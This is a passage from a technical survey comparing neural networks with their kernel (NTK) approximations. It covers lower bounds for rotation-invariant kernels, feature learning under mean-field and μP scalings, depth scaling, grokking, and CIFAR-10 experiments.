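*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a lower bound on test error. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the sphere, the loss is squared error, and n is smaller than d^(ℓ+1) by at least a small power of d. As d grows, no method with a rotation-invariant kernel can then have a lower test error than the best polynomial of degree ℓ. Kernel ridge regression reaches this limit once n exceeds d^ℓ by a small power of d. Learning a cubic therefore takes on the order of d³ examples, which is a million for d = 100. This ignores a constant factor, since the number of cubic harmonics is closer to d³/6.

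For example, suppose the target is x₁³, on a sphere scaled so that each coordinate has variance 1. In high dimensions, its best linear approximation is about 3x₁, which accounts for 60% of its variance. The remaining 40% is the cubic harmonic x₁³ − 3x₁. With 100 coordinates, a kernel machine can learn the linear part from several hundred examples, but its error then stays near 40% of the variance until it has roughly 100,000 examples or more.

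This failure does not show up in the training error. Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that the kernel matrix is approximately a low-degree part plus a multiple of the identity. The identity term acts as a ridge penalty when the machine predicts new inputs, but also lets the machine fit every training label exactly. The fitted function is a smooth low-degree polynomial with a narrow spike at each training point, and the spikes barely affect predictions elsewhere.

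Width imposes a similar limit even with unlimited data. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that random features, meaning a frozen hidden layer of m neurons, can fit only polynomials up to degree ℓ if m is between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1). Linearising the hidden weights gives d times as many parameters and raises the degree by one. In their simulations, random features did no better than a constant prediction on a simple quadratic, and linearised hidden weights did no better on a sum of cubics. A network with hidden neurons placed along the coordinate axes had a much lower error on the cubics. Ghorbani and colleagues used their knowledge of the target to place those neurons, so the experiment doesn't show that gradient descent would find such a network.

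### Why a fixed kernel must serve every direction

A version of this lower bound follows from a counting argument. Let g be a degree-k harmonic with mean square 1, so that always predicting zero has an error of 1. The output of a kernel machine is a weighted sum of the n functions K(x, x₁), …, K(x, xₙ), whatever the labels and the loss. These functions span a space V of at most n dimensions, which depends on the training inputs but not on the labels.

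The best approximation to g in V is its orthogonal projection Pg, so every predictor in V has error at least 1 − ‖Pg‖², where ‖·‖² is the mean square over random inputs.

Now take all B harmonics g₁, …, g_B of degree k, chosen so that each has a mean square of 1 and any two are uncorrelated. If v₁, …, vₙ is an orthonormal basis of V, then

Σₛ ‖Pgₛ‖² = Σₛ Σⱼ ⟨gₛ, vⱼ⟩² ≤ Σⱼ ‖vⱼ‖² = n.

The inequality holds because the squared components of a function vⱼ along uncorrelated directions cannot add up to more than its squared length. V therefore captures at most a fraction n/B of the target, on average over the B harmonics.

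So far, the argument applies to any fixed kernel. If the kernel is rotation-invariant, the bound also applies to each target individually. Rotating the target and all the inputs together leaves the kernel values and the error unchanged, and the rotated inputs are just as likely as the original ones. All rotations of g therefore have the same expected error. Averaging over rotations spreads g evenly over the B harmonics, so

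expected error ≥ 1 − n/B.

For a cubic harmonic in 100 dimensions, a kernel machine trained on 10,000 examples has at least 94% of the error it would have if it always predicted zero. This bound holds for any choice of the machine's coefficients.

A kernel that is not rotation-invariant can do well on a particular target. For instance, K(x, z) = g(x)g(z) learns g from a single noiseless example. But by the averaging step, any such kernel must do badly on most other harmonics of the same degree. The bound does not apply to a trained network, because its final kernel, and therefore the space V, depends on the labels.

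### A single neuron

The same problem arises when the target is one neuron, σ(⟨w, x⟩). Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that if σ is not a polynomial, no fixed power of d gives enough examples for a linearised network's error to approach zero. Gradient descent on a network with one neuron learns such a target from about d log d examples if σ is smooth, bounded and strictly increasing. By this comparison, adding neurons under NTK scaling makes a network worse at learning a single neuron. They attribute this to the scaling, since wide networks with other scalings can still change their features during training.

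Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir proved in 2019 that random features cannot efficiently represent even a single ReLU neuron. For normally distributed inputs, either the number of features or the size of their coefficients must grow exponentially with the input dimension d. Their theorem allows the neuron's weights to grow as a power of d.

An ordinary ReLU neuron, with a weight vector of length 1 and no bias, is easier to approximate roughly. In high dimensions, its best linear approximation leaves 27% of its variance unexplained, and its best quadratic approximation leaves 3.3%. The neuron has no cubic component, so reducing the error further requires learning harmonics of degree 4. For d = 100, the table lists about 5,000 harmonics of degree 2 and 4.4 million of degree 4. A kernel machine can therefore learn this neuron to moderate accuracy, but high accuracy requires far more training examples.

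### What trained networks achieve

Theorists usually compare kernels with trained networks on targets of the form g(Ux), where U picks out a few hidden directions in the d-dimensional input space. These are called multi-index models, or single-index models if there is only one direction. Any method needs at least on the order of d examples, because even one unknown direction has d coordinates. A rotation-invariant kernel needs on the order of dᵏ if g contains a component of degree k.

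Guarantees for networks have improved quickly. Alex Damian and colleagues proved in 2022 that two-layer networks can learn a large class of these targets from about d² examples, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*. In 2024, Jason Lee, Kazusato Oko and colleagues reduced this to about d for single-index models by reusing training examples. Zhang and colleagues prove that about d examples are also enough for polynomials of several directions, with a training time of about d².

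Their proof follows the hidden weights through the early steps of training. They use an activation with σ′(0) = 0 and σ″(0) = 1, so that σ′(⟨w, x⟩) ≈ ⟨w, x⟩ while the weights are small. A gradient step then changes a neuron's weight vector w to approximately

(I − ηaM)w, where M = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ.

Here a is the neuron's output weight, η is the step size and ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example i when the output is zero. Each step multiplies w by the same matrix, so repeated steps amplify the components of w along the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues.

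Suppose the inputs are normally distributed, the loss is squared error and the target is ⟨u, x⟩² − 1 for a hidden unit vector u. The average of M is −2uuᵀ, so each step multiplies the component of w along u by 1 + 2ηa and leaves the others unchanged. In 100 dimensions, the component of a random initial w along u is about a tenth of w's length. If ηa = 0.25, ten steps multiply this component by 58 and bring w to within about 10 degrees of u. With finite data, M also contains noise, but on the order of d examples are enough to keep this noise small.

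With several hidden directions, too many steps would align every neuron with the strongest direction, and too few would leave too much noise. Zhang and colleagues therefore stop training the hidden layer at an intermediate time and then train the output layer. Their theorem assumes normally distributed inputs and requires the average of M to reveal every hidden direction. For a pure cubic harmonic, this average is zero under squared loss, because the labels change sign when x does. They argue that a different loss can usually restore the missing information.

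### Parities and staircases

A parity is the product of some of the coordinates of an input whose entries are all +1 or −1. Different parities are uncorrelated under uniform inputs, so the counting argument applies to them. When d = 100, there are 161,700 parities of three coordinates, so a fixed kernel trained on n examples can capture at most a fraction n/161,700 of such a target on average.

A network can learn a three-way product much more easily if the target also contains simpler terms, as in the staircase function

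h(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The gradient with respect to a neuron's second weight depends on the target h through the average of h(x)σ′(⟨w, x⟩)x₂. This average is zero while the neuron does not respond to x₁, x₂ or x₃. The target's x₁ term first makes some neurons respond to x₁. For a ReLU neuron with a positive weight on x₁ alone, σ′ is 1 when x₁ = 1 and 0 when x₁ = −1, so the x₁x₂ term now contributes ½ to the average. The neuron then starts to respond to x₂, and it can come to respond to x₃ in the same way. Learning x₁ does not help a fixed kernel learn x₁x₂x₃, because it does not change that term's eigenvalue.

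Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues measured this difficulty by a target's leap, which is roughly the largest number of new coordinates that a network must discover at once. According to Zhang and colleagues, Abbe's group proved that about d^L examples are enough for a leap of L. The staircase above has a leap of 1. The isolated parity x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3, so its guarantee is of order d³, no better than the kernel's. In 2020, Amit Daniely and Eran Malach found a larger advantage for networks on parities, but under specially chosen input distributions.

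The theorem of Zhang and colleagues does not cover a related kind of staircase, in which the network can find some directions only after it has found others. They do not know whether about d examples are enough in that case.

### A separation for every input distribution

All these separations assume a particular input distribution, such as a normal one. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, proved the first separation in which the network must succeed under every distribution. This answered a question Feldman and colleagues posed earlier that year.

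In Barzilai's problem, each input has q blocks of q² bits. Every block has a hidden rule, a list of bits that must take particular values, and the label is positive if at least one block satisfies its rule. Any fixed feature map needs at least 2^(cq) features to express all such functions as the sign of a linear combination, where c is a positive constant. A two-layer ReLU network learns them to error ε in time

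exp(O(q^(2/3) log²(q/ε))).

The lower bound on dimension also limits kernels with infinitely many features. If a kernel separated all these functions with a large margin, random projection could compress its features into a small number of dimensions, which would contradict the bound. So the margin must be exponentially small for some of the functions.

Training begins with one gradient step on the hidden layer. The step uses only the sign of each gradient entry and adds random noise to the biases, so a few neurons happen to be active only on a small group of positive examples. The step adds 1 to these neurons' weights for every bit value that occurs in the group. Each of these neurons then counts how many bits of a new input have values that never occurred in the group. If the group satisfies a block's rule, every violation of the rule adds to this count. The output layer combines many of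 these neurons to approximate the rules.

The network is given in advance which bits belong to which block, and it needs an enormous width because useful neurons are so rare. The advantage is also asymptotic. If all the unspecified constants were 1 and we ignored ε, the network's time bound would fall below 2^q only for q above about 100 million. Barzilai therefore settles a question of principle but does not predict an advantage at practical sizes.

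### When the gap closes

The lower bounds for kernels depend on the number of directions the data vary in, which can be far smaller than the number of coordinates. Suppose inputs with 100 coordinates all lie on a sphere in a 10-dimensional subspace. A rotation-invariant kernel depends only on lengths and inner products, so the 90 unused dimensions make no difference. The number of cubic harmonics falls from 171,600 to 210, so a kernel machine can learn a cubic from a modest dataset.

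The gap also shrinks if the data vary mostly in the directions that determine the label and only slightly in the others. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani et al., 2020) analyses this case. If the label depends on directions in which the data vary little, the kernel remains at a disadvantage. Natural images are far from uniform on a sphere, so only experiments can measure the gap for them.

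Sahraee-Ardakan, Emami and colleagues (2022) give a similar warning about theoretical data in *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions*. If n grows in proportion to d and the inputs spread out in every direction, a large class of kernels, including the NTK, makes the same predictions as a linear model on typical test inputs. They also prove that if the target is itself the output of an infinitely wide random network, a linear model achieves the lowest possible error in this limit. Feature learning cannot help there, because the target has no small set of relevant directions to find.

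Some functions are hard for both kernels and trained networks. One example is the parity of an unknown, possibly large subset of the d coordinates. There are 2ᵈ such parities, or about 10³⁰ for d = 100, so a fixed kernel captures almost none of a typical parity. But if there is no noise, each example gives one linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination finds the subset from little more than d examples.

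Barzilai notes that researchers strongly believe standard gradient training cannot learn these parities efficiently either. The counting argument may explain why. With squared loss, the gradient for each weight depends on the target only through the target's correlation with the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight. If this derivative has a mean square of 1, its squared correlation with a parity is at most 2⁻ᵈ on average over all parities. For d = 100, the typical correlation is therefore at most about 10⁻¹⁵, so gradients estimated from any realistic number of examples contain almost no information about which parity is the target.

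## When does a wide network learn features instead?

Whether a network is in the kernel regime depends on how its output is scaled as well as on its width. If we divide the output of a two-layer network with m hidden neurons by m instead of √m, the neurons change substantially during training, however large m is. An infinitely wide network can therefore learn features, which can reduce the number of training examples it needs.

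### Dividing by m instead of √m

Write the network as f(x) = s Σⱼ aⱼσ(hⱼ(x)), where hⱼ(x) is the preactivation of neuron j, s is the output factor, and the initial aⱼ and hⱼ are of order 1. The derivative of the output with respect to each preactivation is of order s, so gradient descent moves each preactivation by some amount cs, where c grows during training. These movements all push the output in the same direction, so together they change it by about m × s × cs = cms². The output has changed by order 1 when c reaches 1/(ms²), and by then each preactivation has moved by about

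cs = 1/(ms).

With s = 1/√m this is 1/√m, which vanishes as the network widens. With s = 1/m it is 1 at any width. (The same quantity, 1/(ms), appeared in the laziness bound of Chizat, Oyallon and Bach.)

Under NTK scaling, the initial output is a sum of large contributions that mostly cancel, so training can fit the data by changing each contribution slightly. Under the 1/m scaling, the initial output is close to zero and each neuron contributes at most about 1/m, so the neurons themselves have to change substantially. The gradients are also smaller, so the learning rate must be m times larger to keep training from slowing down as the network gets wider.

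For example, suppose a ReLU network has standard normal weights and an initial output of zero, and is trained on one input of squared length d with target 1. Under NTK scaling with 10,000 neurons, a neuron whose output weight and preactivation both start at 1 ends training with a preactivation of 1.01.

Under the 1/m scaling, the output weight a and preactivation h of each active neuron follow da/dτ = h and dh/dτ = a, where τ is the running total of the error 1 − f. In the infinite-width limit, averaging the solution over all neurons gives an output of 1 at τ ≈ 0.76. By then, the neuron whose preactivation and output weight both started at 1 has values of about 2.14 for each, and around 18% of the initially active neurons have switched off. The tangent kernel at this input, multiplied by m to account for the larger learning rate, has grown from 1 to about 2.16.

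### The mean-field limit

When the factor is 1/m, the output is an average over neurons, so it depends only on how the neurons' weights are distributed. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, describe training as the movement of this distribution. For squared loss, a neuron with weights θ moves downhill on the function

Ψ(θ) = V(θ) + E[U(θ, θ′)],

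where the average runs over the weights θ′ of all the neurons. V(θ) is minus the average product of the neuron's output and the target, and U(θ, θ′) is the average product of two neurons' outputs. V therefore draws neurons towards useful features, while U pushes them away from features that other neurons already supply. Physicists call this a mean-field description, because each neuron responds only to an average over the others.

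Mei and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent stays close to this limit if the steps are small, it uses each example only once, and the network has many more neurons than weights per neuron. The limiting equation does not depend on the number of neurons, so adding neurons does not change the training time.

The average loss is E[y²] + 2E[V(θ)] + E[U(θ, θ′)], with θ and θ′ drawn independently from the distribution of neurons. U is a kernel, so the loss is a convex function of that distribution. The loss can still be non-convex in the weights, because averaging two distributions differs from averaging two sets of weights. Suppose f(x) is the average of aⱼbⱼx over the neurons and the target is x. As in the two-weight example, a network with every neuron at (aⱼ, bⱼ) = (1, 1) and one with every neuron at (−1, −1) both fit perfectly, but averaging their weights gives an output of zero.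 Averaging their distributions puts half the neurons at each point, which still fits perfectly.

Even so, gradient descent can get stuck. If every neuron starts at (0, 0), where the gradient is zero, none of them moves, even though moving 1% of them straight to (1, 1) would lower the loss. Mei and colleagues compare the neurons to gas particles, which move continuously and cannot jump from one region to another.

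Adding random noise is one way to avoid this problem. Mei and colleagues prove that with noise and weight decay, training generally converges to the minimum of an objective that also rewards a spread-out distribution. The loss at that minimum is close to, but not exactly, the lowest possible.

In *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, Chizat and Bach (2018) prove a convergence result that does not require noise. For networks like two-layer ReLU networks, if gradient flow converges in the infinite-width limit, it converges to a global minimum. The loss must be a convex function of the output, the initial neurons must cover every direction in their weight space, and a technical smoothness condition must hold.

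The proof uses the fact that doubling all of a ReLU neuron's weights, including the output weight, multiplies its contribution by four. If a distribution of neurons is not optimal, adding a small neuron in some direction would reduce the loss. Because the initial neurons cover every direction and continuous movement preserves this coverage, some neurons point close to that direction. The scaling property makes them grow exponentially, so training moves away from the suboptimal distribution. This argument shows that an infinitely wide network with sufficiently spread-out neurons does not converge to spurious minima, although Zimmermann and colleagues proved that such minima can exist at every width.

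The theorem does not give the number of neurons a finite network needs. In an experiment with a four-neuron teacher, Chizat and Bach's student failed with 5 neurons but succeeded with 10 and with 100. To handle the kink in the ReLU, they originally changed how the weights enter the network. According to *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025), later work covers the ordinary ReLU, but the required width is still unknown. For very deep residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, researchers have proved convergence only from starting points near a global minimum.

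### Feature learning or a kernel, but not both

A deep network has more scales to choose. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) consider every scheme in which three quantities are powers of the width m: a fixed multiplier on each layer's weights, the initial size of the trainable weights, and the learning rate. The table shows the main examples. Where it lists three values, they are for the input, hidden and output weights.

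| Scaling | Multipliers | Initial size | Learning rate | Movement of last hidden activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a reduced learning rate | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1/√m, 1/√m | 1/m | 1/√m |
| NTK | 1, 1/√m, 1/√m | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1/√m |
| Maximal update (μP) | √m, 1, 1/√m | 1/√m, 1/√m, 1/√m | 1 | 1 |

They call a scheme stable if the activations and outputs stay bounded as the width grows, and trivial if training leaves the output unchanged in the limit. A scheme learns features if the last hidden layer's activations change by order 1 for some input, training sequence and number of steps. It is in the kernel regime if every gradient step changes the output by a fixed kernel times the loss derivative.

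Yang and Hu prove that every stable, non-trivial scheme either learns features or is in the kernel regime, but not both. The definitions alone allow both, because feature learning concerns hidden activations and the kernel regime concerns the output. For example, a two-layer linear network in which only the first layer trains satisfies both definitions. The theorem assumes a tanh activation or a smooth approximation to the ReLU, and a number of training steps that does not grow with width. The catapult effect does not contradict it, because the number of steps before a catapult grows with the logarithm of the width.

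The theorem implies that a truncated neural tangent hierarchy, which lets the kernel change slightly, cannot be the infinite-width limit of any of these schemes, though it can describe a finite network. It also implies that every feature-learning limit starts with an output of exactly zero. In the kernel regime, the current outputs determine how the outputs change at the next step, but in a feature-learning network the change also depends on the hidden layers. Two networks that both output zero everywhere can respond differently to the same training example, for instance if all the ReLU neurons in one of them are inactive.

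For Adam and similar optimisers, *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) proves a corresponding result in which an "operator regime" replaces the kernel regime. In this regime, the outputs can evolve nonlinearly even though the hidden features stay fixed.

In the kernel limit, training does not change the inner products of the hidden activations. Pre-training is therefore useless in the common procedure of discarding the trained output layer and fitting a new one on those activations, because the result depends only on their inner products. Yang and Hu illustrated this with Word2Vec, a method that represents words as lists of numbers. In the kernel limit, the representations of American cities and states were essentially random, while the feature-learning limit separated the two groups. Finite networks performed worse than the infinitely wide feature-learning network, but approached its performance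 as they widened.

### The rules of μP

The maximal update parameterisation, μP, lets every layer's weights contribute as much as possible to learning without making the network unstable. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) restates it without multipliers, as a set of initial variances and learning rates. The table gives standard values in brackets where they differ from those of μP.

| | Input weights | Hidden weights | Output weights |
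|---|---|---|---|
| Initial variance | 1/d | 1/m | 1/m² (1/m) |
| Learning rate for gradient descent | m (1) | 1 | 1/m (1) |
| Learning rate for Adam | 1 | 1/m (1) | 1/m (1) |

These rules follow from how sums grow. A sum of m terms with random signs has a typical size of √m, so initial hidden weights of size 1/√m give preactivations of order 1. Training aligns the weight changes with the activations, so their effects add up to m times the size of a single change. Each hidden weight should therefore change by only about 1/m. Adam rescales every gradient entry to about 1, so its learning rate for hidden weights must be 1/m.

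Ordinary gradient descent needs different learning rates. In μP, the output weights are of size 1/m, so the gradients for the hidden weights are already about 1/m and a learning rate of 1 is right. The gradients for the input weights are also about 1/m, but each input weight has to change by order 1, so the learning rate must be m. With a single hidden layer, these rules are equivalent to the 1/m scaling.

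Under standard initialisation, the tangent kernel grows in proportion to the width m, so with a fixed learning rate the output diverges when m is large. Scaling the learning rate as 1/m prevents this, but leads to the kernel regime as the width goes to infinity. A network of ordinary width can still learn features under standard initialisation because it is not at the infinite-width limit.

### Copying settings from small networks to large ones

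Training a large model several times to find the best learning rate is too expensive. Under μP, developers can tune a narrow model and use the same settings for a wide one, a method called hyperparameter transfer.

*Tensor Programs V* explains the idea with a sum of n independent random numbers, each with variance 1. Suppose the ideal standard deviation of c(x₁ + … + xₙ) is 2. The best c is then 0.2 for n = 100 and 0.02 for n = 10,000, so reusing 0.2 for the larger sum would make the standard deviation ten times too big. But if we write c = k/√n, the best k is 2 for both. μP similarly expresses the learning rate and other settings in units whose best values should stabilise as the width grows.

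This method requires more than a well-defined limit. Under NTK scaling, which also has one, a narrow network learns features but a very wide one does not, so the best settings for the narrow network may not suit the wide one.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 with standard scaling, the best learning rate changed about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192. Under μP, the best rate at width 128 was also the best at 8,192. *Tensor Programs V* also reports tuning a language model with 40 million weights and using the same settings for one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as training the larger model. The best settings for dropout and weight decay, which limit overfitting, do not transfer in this way.

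The theory of learning-rate transfer is less complete than that of the limit. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Soufiane Hayou with the first formal proof that learning rates transfer across widths, a 2026 result for linear networks. It also cites Lorenzo Noci and colleagues, who found that the sharpness of the loss stays consistent across widths under μP. Since sharpness limits the step size, this helps explain why the best learning rate stays the same.

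Some parts of μP may be unnecessary in practice. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) measure transfer by the fit of the scaling law, its robustness to extrapolation errors and the cost in final loss. They find that standard scaling nearly matches μP once the learning rate is changed for the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors. Successful transfer is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the theory describes a real model. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that, in recent studies, μP's transfer works mainly early in training and extending it requires adjusting the weight decay.

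### Deep networks can become lazy one block at a time

The rules of μP cover changes in width at a fixed depth. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, is a residual network that passes a hidden vector h through L blocks, each of which adds a correction. To keep the total correction under control as L grows, we can multiply each one by L^(−γ), for some γ between ½ and 1:

h → h + L^(−γ)F(h).

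Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, show why the choice of γ matters. Suppose F(h) = w₂w₁h, with a single number in place of the hidden vector. Each block should change h by about 1/L in training, so that L blocks together change it by order 1. This requires w₁ and w₂ to move by about L^(γ−1). The part of the change that is linear in these movements is then of order 1/L, while the part containing their product is of order L^(γ−2). The ratio of the product term to the linear term is

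L^(γ−1).

With γ = ½ and 100 blocks, the ratio is about 0.1, and it goes to zero as the network deepens. Each block then becomes linear in its own weights, even though the hidden vector changes substantially over the whole network. With γ = 1, the ratio stays of order 1. Dey and colleagues call the γ = 1 scheme CompleteP because no layer becomes lazy as width and depth grow.

In tests on transformers with 2 to 128 layers, only CompleteP kept the best learning rate and initial weight size stable across depths. On models with 1.5 billion weights, not counting the embedding layers, it needed 11.8% less computation than μP at the best ratio of width to depth, and 34.4% less in a model with 179 layers. Setting γ = ½ required more computation than μP with no depth correction.

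These results agree with the argument about laziness but do not show that laziness is the cause. *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rules for depth and weight decay without that argument, using conditions on the norms of the weight matrices. It also extends μP to grouped-query attention, in which several parts of an attention layer share some of their weights.

Developers use these methods. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* describes μP as widely applied to ordinary language models and tried experimentally on mixtures of experts, which activate only part of the network for each input. The German AI company Aleph Alpha announced in *In awe at the scale of these tensors* that it had added a variant of μP to its code for large-scale training. The developers of the small language model in *IMU-1* (2026) also used μP, but had not checked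 whether all their changes to training would help at larger scales. Dey and colleagues left CompleteP's use in large, state-of-the-art models to future work.

### Initial weights and output scale

A finite-width network can move gradually between the two regimes. Suppose we multiply the output of a two-layer network under NTK scaling by α. The output factor is then s = α/√m, so the neurons move by about 1/(α√m). They change substantially if α is of order 1/√m (about 0.01 for 10,000 neurons) or smaller. In 2020, Mario Geiger and colleagues found a boundary of this order in experiments with deep networks on several image datasets.

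The size of the initial weights has a similar effect. Blake Woodworth and colleagues analysed it in 2020 in a model with no hidden layer of the usual kind,

f(x) = Σᵢ (uᵢ² − vᵢ²)xᵢ,

where every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at α. The output is linear in x but not in the weights. Gradient flow multiplies uᵢ by some factor and divides vᵢ by the same factor, so the coefficient of xᵢ always has the form 2α² sinh(zᵢ), where the vector z is a weighted sum of the training inputs.

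Suppose the only training example is x = (2, 1) with target 2. Then z = (2k, k), and training ends at the value of k for which the output is 2.

| Initial weight α | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 |

When α is large, z stays small and sinh(z) ≈ z, so the coefficients are proportional to the input. Of all the interpolating solutions, this one has the smallest sum of squared coefficients, and kernel regression would find it too. When α is small, z is large and sinh(z) grows exponentially, so the larger input coordinate receives nearly all the weight. This solution has the smallest sum of absolute values, so it tends to use few coordinates. The model has four weights in every row of the table, so width does not cause the change.

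Small initial weights also make learning more abrupt. Suppose a network has two separate parts, each a product ab of two weights, with targets 2 and 1, and all four weights start at ε. Under gradient flow, each product stays near zero and then rises quickly. With ε = 0.1, the products reach half their targets at times 1.3 and 2.3. With ε = 0.001, these times are 3.6 and 6.9, so the gap between them more than triples.

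*Neural Quadratic Forms* (Ziyin, Xu et al., 2026) shows that this behaviour is common. When their weights are close to zero, many smooth networks, including transformers' attention layers, are approximately quadratic in those weights. Under further conditions on the data, they learn one pattern after another, and the steps are further apart when the initial weights are smaller. If there are so many patterns that the steps blur together, the loss can follow a smooth power law instead.

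Lavie and colleagues point out that initialisation, learning rate and width act together, so none of them determines the regime of a very wide network by itself.

### Grokking as a late departure from the kernel regime

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on arithmetic tasks, such as addition modulo a prime number, could fit their training examples long before they performed well on new ones. They called this delayed improvement grokking.

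Tanishq Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023 that grokking can occur when a network leaves the kernel regime late in training. The network first fits the training set with its initial features, which do not suit the task, and then slowly learns better ones while the training loss is already low. They demonstrated this in a two-layer network learning a polynomial without weight decay, and controlled the delay before it generalised by changing the output scale. Their explanation requires a dataset large enough for the network to learn the rule eventually, but small enough for it to fit the examples without the rule.

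Weight decay can cause the same transition. Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues proved in 2023 that certain networks with large initial weights (scale α) and weak decay (strength λ) stay near a kernel solution until a time of about (1/λ) ln α, then move away from it quickly.

Woodworth's four-weight model shows how this happens. Without decay, the product uᵢvᵢ stays at α². Decay multiplies it by exp(−2λt). As long as the model fits its training example, its coefficients at time t are therefore the ones it would have reached without decay from initial weights of α exp(−λt).

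When α = 10, λ = 0.001 and the true rule is y = x₁, the model fits the training example almost exactly within 0.01 units of time, with coefficients of 0.80 and 0.40. If the test inputs have independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, the test error is then 0.20. At time 2,300 the effective initial weight has fallen to 1, but the test error is still 0.19. The test error falls to 0.012 by time 4,600 and to 0.0001 by time 6,900. After the initial fit, the training error stays close to zero.

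*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) compares the solutions before and after the transition. Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many weight settings give the same function. It assigns each solution a local learning coefficient λ (unrelated to weight decay), which measures how quickly the volume of nearby weights with a loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε decreases. That volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ, so a lower coefficient means that more of the nearby weights have low loss. For the loss (ab − 1)², the coefficient is ½ at every minimum, compared with 1 for a two-weight model whose loss curves upwards in every direction at its minimum.

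If two solutions fit n examples equally well, their Bayesian free energies differ by the difference in their learning coefficients times ln n, so the solution with the lower coefficient has more posterior probability when n is large. Cullen and colleagues derive these coefficients for two-layer networks with squared activations, using the kernel approximation for early training and learned features for late training. On modular addition, they associate the memorising solution with a higher coefficient than the generalising one. In their experiments, estimates of the coefficient during training tracked the start of generalisation.

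This theory does not predict when a network will switch. The Bayesian result concerns a growing number of examples, whereas grokking happens over time on a fixed dataset. Cullen and colleagues therefore leave the timing to training dynamics, which Kumar's and Lyu's explanations address.

Researchers still disagree about what causes grokking in general. Some attribute it to changes in the size of the weights, but this does not easily explain Kumar and colleagues' example, which uses no weight decay. Others describe it as a phase transition or as the gradual formation of a specific algorithm inside the network.

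A more direct difficulty for the kernel-regime account is that, as Cullen and colleagues note, Jack Miller and colleagues observed similar behaviour in linear regression. A linear regression has fixed features, so it cannot grok by learning new ones. However, its training set may vary very little in some direction that matters on new inputs. Errors in that direction barely affect the training loss and take a long time to disappear, but they can dominate the test loss. A delay between fitting and generalising therefore does not show that a network has left the kernel regime unless its tangent kernel also changes during the delay.

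## How do real networks compare with their kernels?

Theory does not settle how closely an ordinary network, with layers of moderate width and a large learning rate, matches its kernel machine. Researchers have therefore compared the accuracy of the two and tracked how the tangent kernel changes during training. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Both networks and kernels have since become more accurate.

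### Linearised networks that cannot fit their data

Chizat and colleagues pushed standard image classifiers into the kernel regime by subtracting each network's initial output and multiplying the result by a constant α. For VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, test accuracy fell as α rose from 1 to 10⁷ and eventually levelled off. They then gave VGG-11 eight times as many channels (the convolutional counterpart of neurons) and ResNet-18 seven times as many, and trained each network both normally and with α = 10⁷. With α = 10⁷, the ReLUs stayed active on the same inputs as at the start of training, which suggests that the networks had become linear in their weights.

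| Widened network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| VGG-11, trained normally | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| ResNet-18, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-18, trained normally | 99.4% | 91.0% |

Fixed features do not fully explain these gaps of 28 and 34 percentage points. The linearised models have far more weights than training examples, so they should be able to fit the data exactly, yet they misclassified 39% and 45% of the training images. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning. The kernel's eigenvalues differ so much in size that gradient descent barely reduces some patterns of error in any practical training time.

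*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) reports the same problem with networks that end in global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions in the image. Pooling worsens the conditioning by a factor equal to the number of pixels, which is 1,024 for CIFAR-10. After more than ten million steps, the linearised network still had training accuracy below 90% and test accuracy of about 70%. Both the exact kernel and the ordinary network of the same design did better.

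Other fixed features also did much better than Chizat's linearised networks. Random features reached 84.2% on CIFAR-10, and hand-designed wavelet features reached 82.3%.

### Solving for the kernel machine exactly

Arora and colleagues avoided slow training by computing the kernel matrix of an infinitely wide convolutional network and solving a linear system for the coefficients. They compared each kernel with a network of the same depth and 1,024 channels per layer, trained with plain stochastic gradient descent on squared loss. To keep the comparison fair, they left out data augmentation, weight decay and batch normalisation (a rescaling of activations during training). The table shows test accuracy.

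| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

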